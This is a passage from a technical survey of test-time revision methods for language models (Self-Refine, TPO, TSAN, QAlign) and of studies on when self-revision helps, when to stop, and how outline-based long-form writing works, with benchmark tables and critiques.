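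A weak model can fail both at criticizing a draft and at revising it. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, often couldn't write feedback in the required format. Even when given correct feedback, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation.

### TPO: putting a score difference into words

Self-Refine has no outside check on whether the fourth draft is better than the first. TPO, which Li and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2025, adds a reward model:

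1. Sample $N$ answers to the prompt $x$, score them, and store the answers and scores in a cache.
2. Take the best answer $v$ and the worst answer $\hat v$ from the cache. Ask the base model to explain why one was chosen and the other rejected. Li and colleagues call this explanation the "textual loss".
3. Ask the model to turn the explanation into instructions for improving $v$, the "textual gradient".
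4. Sample $N$ new answers that follow the instructions, score them and add them to the cache.
5. Carry out steps 2 to 4 a total of $D$ times, then return the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

With $M$ for the base model and $P$ for the three prompt templates, one round is

$$\mathcal{L} = M\big(P_{\text{loss}}(x, v, \hat v)\big), \qquad g = M\big(P_{\text{grad}}(\mathcal{L})\big), \qquad v_{\text{new}}^{(1)}, \dots, v_{\text{new}}^{(N)} \sim M\big(P_{\text{update}}(g)\big)$$

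In the paper's main example, a user asks for some of the best universities for studying robotics. Four sampled answers score −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5, so the third becomes the chosen answer and the first the rejected one. According to the textual loss, the chosen answer is more comprehensive because it lists five universities, while the rejected answer lists only one and gives less detail. The textual gradient then suggests adding details such as programs, professors, facilities, job placement rates and industry partnerships.

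The explanation is a guess, because the reward model outputs only a number and the prompt for the textual loss contains the two answers and their labels but not their scores. The reward model may have preferred the third answer for its layout. The two middle drafts are left out of the critique, even though comparing the answers that scored −0.3 and −3.5 might be more useful than a comparison with an obviously poor answer. The worst answer also stays in the cache, so each round compares an improved draft with the same bad one unless an even worse one appears.

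Another of the paper's examples shows what a critique can miss. A user asks whether there are AI tools for 2D animation, and the chosen answer lists seven programs, but its descriptions of Pencil2D and Krita mention no AI features. The critique praises the list as comprehensive, and the instructions are to group the programs better and add prices and system requirements. The rewrite adds headings and prices but still presents both programs as AI tools.

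With the paper's usual settings, $N = 5$ and $D = 2$, the base model writes 5 answers at the start and 5 more in each of the two rounds, or 15 in total. Each round also needs one call for the explanation and one for the instructions, which brings the total to 19 calls. The general formula is $N(D+1) + 2D$. The answers in each batch can be generated in parallel, but the explanation, instructions and new answers have to follow one another, so the 19 calls take seven stages.

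### What TPO achieves

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had no preference training. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems with known solutions. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and one that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. All TPO rows below use the same reward model.

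| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| with TPO, N = 5, D = 2 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| with TPO, N = 20, D = 5 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| Same model after DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| with TPO, N = 5, D = 2 | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

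With a second reward model, the model without preference training scored 70.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This took 19 calls.

Some of this gain probably comes from length. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 23.7 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 5.2. Requests for more examples and detail produce longer answers. The Arena-Hard figures are not corrected for length. The MATH-500 result is less vulnerable to this problem because the answers are either right or wrong. But Li and colleagues do not compare it with best-of-15 on the same problems, so it's unclear how much of the ten-point gain comes from revising and how much from choosing among 15 attempts.

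On conversational prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred TPO with 15 answers to best-of-30 65.2% of the time and to best-of-60 57.5% of the time. The test used 100 prompts drawn from three datasets. If that was the total, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the result against best-of-60 could be chance. The result against best-of-30 is more convincing, although the judge's preference for long answers may have helped TPO here too.

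A plain-revision baseline tests whether the rejected answer is useful by having the model criticise and improve the best cached answer without seeing a worse one. On the untuned model, this baseline also raised the average reward of the new drafts, and TPO scored higher only from the second round. On models that had already been through preference training, TPO kept improving the drafts while plain revision added little. The contrast between good and bad answers therefore contributes something, but much of the early gain comes from asking for another draft with any critique at all.

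More rounds can substitute for more answers per round. Li and colleagues found similar rewards with 15 answers per round over two rounds, 10 over three, and 5 over four. By the formula above, these settings take 49, 46 and 33 calls. The four-round setting takes the fewest calls, but it needs 13 successive stages, compared with 7 for the two-round setting.

On HH-RLHF prompts, the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's drafts fell with each round of TPO, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions. TPO caches the answers from every round and returns the best one, so the final score can't be lower than the best of the first five. For such a model, TPO gives about the same result as best-of-5 sampling but takes more computation.

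These models are all from 2024, and the gains look smaller on newer ones. In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran TPO on gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 61.6 to 63.9, and its score on Arena-Hard 2, a later version of Arena-Hard, rose from 72.5 to 75.2. Its MATH-500 score fell from 96.0 to 95.0, but that benchmark may be too easy to show a benefit, since the model already solved 96% of the problems without TPO.

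### Is a "textual gradient" a gradient?

TPO takes its gradient and update prompts from *TextGrad* (2024), a framework that imitates automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute gradients when training neural networks. An ordinary gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. If the loss is smooth, a small enough step against the gradient must reduce it. A written instruction, by contrast, has no defined step size, two runs of the model may follow it differently, and the result may be worse than the original.

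*TextGrad* calls automatic differentiation "a strong analogy". The best defence of the analogy is that written criticism can indicate how to change a draft, whereas a score can only rank it. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) give the example of a program that draws a unicorn. A comment that the horn needs a clearer shape identifies what to edit, while a low score leaves the writer to try changes at random. Their method compares each new version with the best so far and keeps the comments from every comparison, including those the new version lost. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, search with directional feedback converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, while search by scores alone slows down exponentially as that number grows. They offer this theory as motivation for the method and acknowledge that textual feedback "is not a literal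 gradient", is sometimes contradictory, and lacks the convergence guarantees of gradient descent.

The evidence against taking the analogy between feedback and gradients literally comes from prompt optimisation, which searches for one set of instructions that works for many questions. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such methods with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They reasoned that false training labels should do serious harm if feedback behaved like a gradient, but they found no significant drop in accuracy when they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. In most comparisons, a single request for a better prompt did about as well as the full chain of loss, gradient and update. The only significant exception was on the logic puzzles. A hundred steps on the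 same 30 questions also produced no overfitting. These tests could have missed small effects, since the main comparisons had roughly a 79% chance of detecting a large one.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback is mostly general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely depends on any one question. In one case, a critic's false claim that the logic puzzles always have definite answers led to a prompt that all but forbade the answer "unknown". This raised accuracy because the model had been giving that answer far too often.

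These results don't transfer directly to revising a single answer, which is a different task, but TPO's critiques can be just as general. For a question about getting water in the desert, the textual gradient includes suggestions to add specific examples, limitations, extra tips and references. Those suggestions would fit almost any answer to almost any question. A direct test would be to swap the chosen and rejected labels and check whether the drafts still improve. Li and colleagues' plain-revision baseline is a milder test, because it removes the rejected answer rather than mislabeling it. For now, "textual gradient" is best understood as a name for editing instructions, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that further rounds will converge on a good answer.

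### TSAN: combining several drafts

TPO's instructions concern one draft, even if another has a better opening or a clearer example. TSAN, the method of Mo and colleagues, released in November 2025, tries to merge the strengths of several:

1. Sample answers, score them with a reward model, and put the best $k$ into one numbered list.
2. Ask the model to analyse how well each answer addresses the question and where it is strong or weak.
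3. Give the model the question, the answers and the analysis, and ask for a new answer that combines their strengths.
4. Criticise the combined answer and generate $M$ revised versions from the critique. Score all the new answers and carry the best $k$ into the next round.

After $T$ rounds, TSAN returns the highest-scoring answer from any round. The main experiments use $k = 4$, $M = 4$ and three or five rounds. Assuming four initial answers, three rounds take about 28 calls, compared with 22 for TPO with four answers per round.

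The name comes from self-attention, the operation in which a language model computes numerical weights for how much each token should draw on the others. TSAN calls the question a "query", the list of answers both "keys" and "values", and the written analysis an "attention score". The procedure amounts to comparing four drafts and writing a fifth, without numerical weights, so this analogy is even looser than the one with gradients.

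TSAN and TPO each did better on some benchmarks when run for five rounds on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT. TSAN scored higher on Arena-Hard 2 (8.5 against 6.0) and on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses the right requests (78.8 against 76.6). TPO had the higher raw AlpacaEval win rate (22.15 against 17.05) and solved more MATH-500 problems (32.0% against 28.2%). Mo and colleagues' claim to surpass the best existing method therefore doesn't hold for this model. Their baselines are also oddly low. The unrevised model solves 22.0% of MATH-500, while Li and colleagues report 61.8% for the uncompressed version, and compression alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

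On gpt-oss-20B, TSAN beat TPO on all seven measures, including 82.8 against 75.2 on Arena-Hard 2. With Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model available only through an API, TSAN raised the Arena-Hard 2 score from 47.3 to 72.1 and the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 68.4 to 71.7. However, the length-controlled win rate fell from 65.1 to 57.6, and the average reward on HH-RLHF also fell. This pattern suggests that the judge preferred the revised answers mainly because they were longer, since merging four drafts can easily lengthen an answer.

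Mo and colleagues also report that TSAN steadily raised the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which TPO failed. They suggest that small models are better at comparing concrete answers than at acting on an abstract critique. This is plausible, and it would make TSAN the better choice for small models. But the comparison is fair only if both papers plot the average score of the new drafts, because the best score so far can never go down.

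### QAlign: revising without criticism

Faria and Smith considered using self-refinement to produce new drafts but decided against it, citing evidence that even strong models often can't judge their own reasoning or locate their errors. QAlign instead uses the random cuts and acceptance rule given earlier. Its drafts form a Markov chain, meaning each draft depends only on the one before it, and the chain converges to the target $\pi^*$ from any starting draft.

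This works because the acceptance rule corrects for how easily the procedure moves between two drafts. The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule multiplies the target's preference for the new draft by the relative ease of going back:

$$\underbrace{e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \, \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)}}_{\text{target's preference}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{|y_{\text{old}}|}{|y_{\text{new}}|}}_{\text{ease of going back}}$$

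The two drafts share their beginning and the base model writes both endings, so the base-model probabilities cancel. The incomputable sum $Z$ also cancels, which leaves only the scores and the length ratio, which is needed because a cut at any particular point is less likely in a longer draft. If a critic rewrote the draft, the base-model probabilities would no longer cancel. The program would then need the probability of every rewrite and of its reversal, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

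QAlign chooses its final answer by comparing the drafts in the chain, rather than returning the one with the highest score. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote. For open-ended text, it picks the draft that shares the most wording with the others. A single draft that the reward model scored too highly is therefore unlikely to be chosen.

Faria and Smith tested the method on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model without preference training, using 1,024 drafts per question. The last row of the table gives results for the same model after DPO.

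| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N does much worse than a majority vote that ignores the reward model, so the top-scoring answer is clearly a poor choice here. QAlign uses the same reward model and beats both. Its overall lead over the DPO model is less consistent, since it comes from MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, and the DPO model is slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks. Only IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions such as a required format, involves open-ended writing, so the results are weak evidence about essays or long reports.

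The average cut falls in the middle of a draft, so each step generates about half a draft, and 1,024 drafts need roughly as many tokens as 512 independent ones. With enough hardware, someone can generate 1,024 independent answers at once, but QAlign must finish each draft before starting the next.

### What happens when the critique is wrong

Suppose the user with red wine on a wool carpet has received a sound draft, but the critique recommends chlorine bleach, which damages wool, as a stronger treatment.

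Self-Refine has the weakest protection because its rewrite includes the bleach, and only later feedback from the same model could remove it. In TPO, the bad instruction affects all five new answers, but the good draft stays in the cache. If the reward model gives the bleach answers lower scores, the user gets the good draft and the round has wasted seven calls. If it scores them higher for sounding thorough, TPO returns one of them and may build on it in the next round.

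TSAN gives the model more information, since three other good drafts may all recommend cold water and blotting. A careful comparison could show that the bleach appears in only one draft. But the request to combine strengths could also lead the model to copy a dangerous tip from one draft into an otherwise good answer. Mo and colleagues don't test how often either happens.

QAlign doesn't use written criticism, so bad advice can't mislead it, though the base model may still write the same mistake unprompted. But QAlign is inefficient at fixing local errors. To change something 100 tokens into a 1,000-token draft, it must make its random cut within the first 100 tokens, which happens in about one step in ten. It then discards at least 900 tokens that may have been fine, and accepts the replacement only if it scores well enough as a whole. A model given an accurate critique could rewrite only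 the faulty sentence.

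## When revision helps and when to stop

To improve a draft, a model has to find a fault, know what to put in its place, and make the change without spoiling the rest. In the carpet example, it must notice that bleach damages wool, know a safer treatment, and swap one for the other without dropping the sound advice about cold water and blotting. Most tests of revision compare only the first and last drafts, so they can't show which step failed. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 address this by doing one of the steps for the model.

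### Finding the fault

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) contains 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from South Korean universities, California bar exam questions, and mathematics problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 checks every answer against the list, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria.

A model gets up to five turns, a first answer and four revisions. In self-refinement, it receives only its previous answer and can stop early. In guided refinement, the prompt also lists the criteria the previous answer failed. The table shows the percentage of problems passed.

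| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The three strongest models gained about two points when revising on their own and 50 to 80 points when the prompt named what was missing. Lee and colleagues also tested two models with the complete checklist instead of a list of failed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 48.2%. So the models could write much better answers than they did, but they mostly lacked information about what a good answer had to contain.

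The guided scores probably overstate how well models can repair a fault, though. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the solution. Some failed criteria may also be points that one examiner wanted, which even a careful reader of the draft couldn't have guessed.

When feedback in the prompt disclosed only half of the criteria, models addressed those but still struggled with the other half. A larger reasoning budget raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on every turn, but the score still barely rose from one turn to the next.

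Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there without any guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while GPT-5 did poorly in law and better in mathematics and statistics.

The models were also bad at judging when to stop. On average they ended self-refinement around the third or fourth turn, with more than two-thirds of the problems still failing. Self-Refine relies on the same judgment when it lets the model end the loop.

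### Knowing what would be right

A model may be able to detect that an answer is wrong without being able to produce a better one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately on 709 four-choice mathematical reasoning questions. Five models answered every question, then were shown their answer and asked to keep or change it.

The models did detect errors on the mathematical questions. They changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model, but accuracy hardly changed. On a second task, rating film reviews from 1 to 10, they changed wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

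Tao and colleagues told the models only whether each first answer was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three options would correct a third of its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, no better than guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected about 17%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single bit of feedback often isn't enough to make a model abandon a wrong answer it is confident in.

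GPT-4o scored 79.1% when it revised unaided and 86.5% when it was told which answers were wrong. Some of the gain came from keeping correct answers, because the models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right.

Simple accounting shows how a model can detect errors and still gain nothing. Suppose a share $a$ of the first answers is right. The model changes right answers with probability $p_r$ and wrong ones with probability $p_w$, and a fraction $f$ of the changed wrong answers come out right. Every changed right answer is a loss, so revision raises accuracy only if

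$$\frac{p_w}{p_r} > \frac{a}{(1-a)\,f}$$

To break even, a model that starts at 80% accuracy and corrects a third of the wrong answers it changes must be more than 12 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy, a model that corrects 41% of the wrong answers it changes must be about 46 times as likely. Unaided revision is therefore harder to justify when the first draft is better, because the model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones it could spoil.

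### Making the change

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested revision with feedback that was certain to be correct, using tasks that a program can check. One group of tasks required a passage of an exact length that kept certain phrases, and another required given words in specified positions. A third required a set number of sentences that avoided certain words or stayed within a length limit. After every draft, the program listed all remaining violations, including how many words to add or cut. Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases per group, with up to eight revisions per case. The table shows success rates for some of the models, in percent.

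| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Following an exact instruction about a short text is close to a solved problem for the two best models, but clearly not for the others. The top two and the Gemini and DeepSeek models below them were all released in 2026. These figures include first drafts that were already correct, and each model revised its own first draft, so a low score could partly reflect a poor first draft.

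Jiang and colleagues tested whether models differ in how well they revise by giving them the same drafts, though only for four small open models and the exact-length tasks. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM itself 8.3%. Llama did better with other models' drafts than with its own, where it succeeded 76.2% of the time. The gaps between these models therefore reflect differences in how well they revise.

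When the requested change was anywhere from cutting 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the text's length unchanged. Qwen3 32B cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and added too few when asked to lengthen one. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently more accurate.

Llama 3.1 8B's drafts got worse with each round of TPO, and it passed only 30.1% of RefineBench problems with guidance, but it averaged 75.8% when given exact feedback on form. A small model may therefore revise decently when the instruction is concrete and the fix requires no knowledge it lacks. TPO's broad advice and RefineBench's bar exam questions don't meet those conditions.

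Revision can also damage parts that were fine. Lee and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 revised its RefineBench answers unaided, 19.1% of all results went from correct to incorrect between the second and third turns, and 8.1% went the other way. These must be shares of checklist items, since the model passed only about 8% of whole problems. Its reasoning also became 69.7% shorter after the first turn, and much less of it went into checking and correcting.

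### Why later rounds add so little

Tao and colleagues also compared revising an answer with answering the question again, running both procedures ten times for each model and task. On the film ratings, revision was significantly worse for all five models, with squared errors 8% to 29% higher. On the mathematical questions, it made no clear difference for four models and was worse for the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

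On the third task, reasoning about the order of events, revision raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8% (p = 0.002). Tao and colleagues report no significant gain anywhere, but this one is in their own table and would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 comparisons. It is a small exception to a fairly consistent pattern, which newer models also fit. On the mathematical questions, GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revising.

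Revision made film ratings worse partly because the prompt presented the first rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A neutral prompt, which asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

To compare several passes, Tao and colleagues express the gain from pass $k$ in bits:

$$\Delta I^{(k)} = \log_2 \frac{p^{(k)}(y^*)}{p^{(k-1)}(y^*)}$$

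Here $p^{(k)}(y^*)$ is the share of repeated runs that give the correct answer $y^*$ after pass $k$. Going from 50% to 60% gains 0.26 bits, and going back loses the same amount. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, this measure is accuracy on a different scale. They tried up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Self-revision levelled off immediately. Showing a model another model's answer helped only on the first step, and only when the other model was stronger.

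They argue that the first answer came from the question alone, so rereading it adds no evidence about the truth. This is correct for an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion the question allows. But a real model does limited computation in each pass, and a second pass can catch a slip in the first, just as a person may find a mistake by adding a column of figures twice. The argument is a good reason to expect little from unaided revision, but it doesn't prove the gain is zero.

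What does the text itself do as the rounds go on? Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They measured every change as an edit distance, the number of single-character edits between two versions divided by the length of the longer one. At the normal sampling temperature, which allows some randomness, the average change in round $t$, counting from zero, closely followed

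$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

The first four rounds change about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% of the text. After that, the model mostly adjusts punctuation and phrasing. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

Wu and colleagues call this process textual relaxation and propose stopping when the edit distance stays below 2% and the word count changes by less than 3% for two consecutive rounds. The rule takes little compute because it needs no reward model. But they instructed the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrase, which must have made the text more likely to settle. The text could behave very differently if the model were instructed to add detail every round.

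Gemini 3.5 Flash also compared three versions of ten abstracts and preferred the tenth revision every time. It gave that version a perfect average of 5 for clarity, conciseness and style, against 4.1 to 4.7 for the first revision. This is weak evidence that the settled text is better, because the test used only ten abstracts and one machine judge. Abstracts are also far shorter than the documents people most want help with.

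Revision can also get stuck on drafts that are still wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the kind of constraint, repeated an earlier draft exactly, and more than half ended in one repeated draft or a short loop, even though the program kept listing what was wrong. Among runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with the most repetition had about 95% lower odds of succeeding in the next four than those with none, after adjustment for how far the draft was from its target.

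Deleting the earlier conversation often stopped the repetition without solving the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reset made a new draft 42 percentage points more likely on the next step but raised final success by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5.0 points. With other models and tasks, a reset sometimes made repetition more likely.

### How the task and the model change the answer

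*GIER* (Dewri, 2025) reports round-by-round results for GPT-4.1 on three tasks with 100 examples each. The prompt describes typical flaws, called gaps, such as an explanation that leaves out some of the evidence. In every round, the model scores its latest answer on each gap, explains the scores and revises the answer.

In SciFact, the model must justify a verdict on a scientific claim by quoting an abstract, and recall is the share of independent lines of evidence it finds. In PrivacyQA, it selects the sentences in a privacy policy that answer a question. In e-SNLI, it explains whether one sentence follows from another and is scored on how much of a human explanation its reasoning covers.

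| Round | SciFact recall | Change from previous round | PrivacyQA recall | PrivacyQA precision | e-SNLI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +8.3% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | +5.4% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.86 | +1.7% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.86 | +0.1% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.85 | −0.9% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

SciFact recall stops improving after three rounds. On e-SNLI, revision never beats the first answer. PrivacyQA recall is still rising in the fifth round because the model selects more sentences, which also lowers precision. The number of unanswerable PrivacyQA questions that the model treats as answerable also rises, from 21 to 33 out of 50.

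Adding the gap descriptions to the first prompt raised SciFact recall from 0.63 to 0.74 before any revision, and five rounds of revision added another 0.11. Stating the criteria at the start therefore improved recall as much as the five rounds of revision did. This fits the RefineBench result that models do far better once they have the checklist.

Whether revision helps depends on the model as well as the task. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied I2S+, a procedure that draws lessons from a worked example, applies them to a new question, and then refines the resulting chain of reasoning. In each refinement round, the model suggests changes, reviews them and carries out the best one. The table shows accuracy in percent before refinement and after three rounds. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to the open-ended engineering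 and general questions.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 41.32 → 41.99 | 48.00 → 51.33 | 54.00 → 60.00 |
| GPQA | 40.30 → 42.42 | 53.30 → 54.05 | 59.60 → 63.03 |
| Engineering | 43.04 → 42.68 | 40.04 → 39.16 | 51.04 → 53.28 |
| General | 57.16 → 56.64 | 51.72 → 48.20 | 66.64 → 68.40 |

The 14-billion-parameter model improved on all four sets. Both smaller models improved on the two sets with definite answers and got worse on the open-ended ones. On general questions, the 7-billion-parameter model lost more than the smallest model did, so size is only part of the explanation. The AIME gains are also smaller than they look, since the competition has 30 problems and a gain of 3.33 points is one more problem solved.

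The most useful round of revision also varies. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked on GPQA after one round, at 55.16%, while the 14-billion-parameter model made its largest gain in the third round. Using the same number of rounds for every model and task would waste computation in some cases and miss improvements in others.

The same experiments also tested ordinary Self-Refine, whose benefit depended more clearly on model size. Compared with answering directly, it helped the 14-billion-parameter model on all four sets, the 7-billion-parameter model on three and the smallest model on only one.

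### A stopping rule

Suppose a program keeps the best draft it has found, as TPO does and Self-Refine does not. Let $b_t$ be that draft's score after $t$ rounds and $s_{t+1}$ the score of the next draft. Another round is worth running if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; s_{t+1} - b_t)\big] > \lambda\, c_{t+1}$$

The left side is the expected improvement, which can't be negative because the program discards a worse draft. On the right, $c_{t+1}$ is the computation the round uses, and $\lambda$ is the improvement that one unit of computation would bring elsewhere. If gains keep shrinking and the computation per round doesn't fall, the program only needs to look one round ahead, because once a round isn't worth its computation, no later round will be.

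Dewri's SciFact percentages are relative changes. In absolute terms, the five rounds change recall by about 6.1, 4.3, 1.4, 0.1 and −0.8 points. If the computation for one round could gain two points elsewhere, the program should stop after two rounds. It should stop after three rounds if the gain elsewhere would be one point, and after one round if it would be five. These averages slightly understate the value of continuing, because a program that kept the best draft of each answer would avoid some of the losses they include, as long as it could identify the best draft from its score.

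Measuring recall requires a list of correct evidence, which nobody has for a new question. A developer would therefore measure the gains on sample prompts with known answers and fix the number of rounds in advance. Without such a sample, the program can use the last observed gain to estimate the next. With a two-point threshold on SciFact, it would stop after the third round, one round late.

Each round may also require more compute as the gains shrink. GIER's prompts contain all the earlier analyses and drafts, and by the fifth round on PrivacyQA they reach up to 20,296 tokens. Later rounds should therefore require stronger justification.

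The rule also depends on choosing the right measure. On PrivacyQA, the first round raises recall by seven points and lowers precision by seven. With a two-point threshold, a developer who cares only about finding every relevant sentence should run at least three rounds, while one who averages recall and precision should run none.

When revision stops improving the answer, the remaining computation can be used to draw fresh samples. Wang and colleagues compared I2S+ with a majority vote among 32 independent answers, which took a roughly similar number of calls. The vote won four of six comparisons, including all three on AIME. I2S+ won the other two, the larger win being 63.03% to 60.31%. Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, so the natural equivalent for open-ended text is best-of-N.

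An outside check may help more than either, because it adds information the model doesn't have. A program can run tests on code or verify that each quotation in a report appears in its source. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, even a check that returned only "right" or "wrong" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.4 points over unaided revision. Reliable feedback can also justify more rounds of revision. On Jiang and colleagues' exact-length tasks, several models were still making progress near the eighth revision, so two or three rounds would have been too few.

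Revision of a particular answer can stop earlier than average results suggest. If a draft exactly repeats an earlier one and still fails a check, another round with the same model will probably fail too. Switching to a different model may then help more than clearing the conversation, since Llama 3.1 8B often repaired drafts that GLM-4 9B could not.

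## Planning the structure of a long document

An outline gives the topics of a long document, their order and sometimes a length for each part. The planning described earlier instead uses predicted scores to choose between versions of the text. In a report on electric buses, an outline might call for 500 words on charging, while predicted scores would determine which of two drafts of that section to keep.

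Without a plan, a model can lose track of a long task. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was asked to write a diary with 40 entries but stopped after three, at 313 tokens. A story in the same paper reads normally through chapter 18 but later breaks down into phrases like "forward looking optimism prevailed sustaining momentum". The paper's method raises the probability of a section title at regular intervals, and with it the model finished the diary in nearly 6,000 tokens.

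According to *Lost in Stories* (2026), newer language models can write stories of tens of thousands of words, but they often contradict facts they established earlier. The paper tested a range of models with 2,000 prompts and found that most contradictions concern facts and timing. They tend to appear around the middle of a story, in passages where the model's next-token predictions are less certain.

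### Writing from a fixed outline

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, tested eight models and found that none could write much more than 2,000 words, even when the prompt requested 10,000. They traced the limit to fine-tuning. When they trained a model on answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, it wrote at most about 600, 900 or 1,800. Their workaround, AgentWrite, leaves the model frozen and splits the job:

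1. The model turns the user's request into an outline. Each line gives the main point of one part and a length between 200 and 1,000 words.
2. The model writes the first part.
3. For every later part, the prompt contains the request, the whole outline and all the text so far, and asks only for the next part.
4. A program joins the parts together.

(The LongWriter models, which Bai and colleagues later fine-tuned on AgentWrite's output, write long texts in one pass and are not a test-time method.)

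Suppose a city wants a 3,000-word report on replacing its 100 diesel buses with electric ones. AgentWrite might plan six parts of 500 words, covering the current fleet, the available buses, costs, charging, winter operation and a recommendation. This takes seven calls, one for the plan and one for each part, and the model rereads 7,500 words of its own text. For a 20,000-word text in parts of the same size, it would reread 390,000 words, so writing the parts in parallel is tempting.

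Bai and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4o on requests that specified a length. The length score is 100 for an exact match and falls to zero when the text is a third of the requested length or four times that length. A 2,000-word response to a request for 3,000 words would score 75. GPT-4o also graded the quality of the texts, ignoring length.

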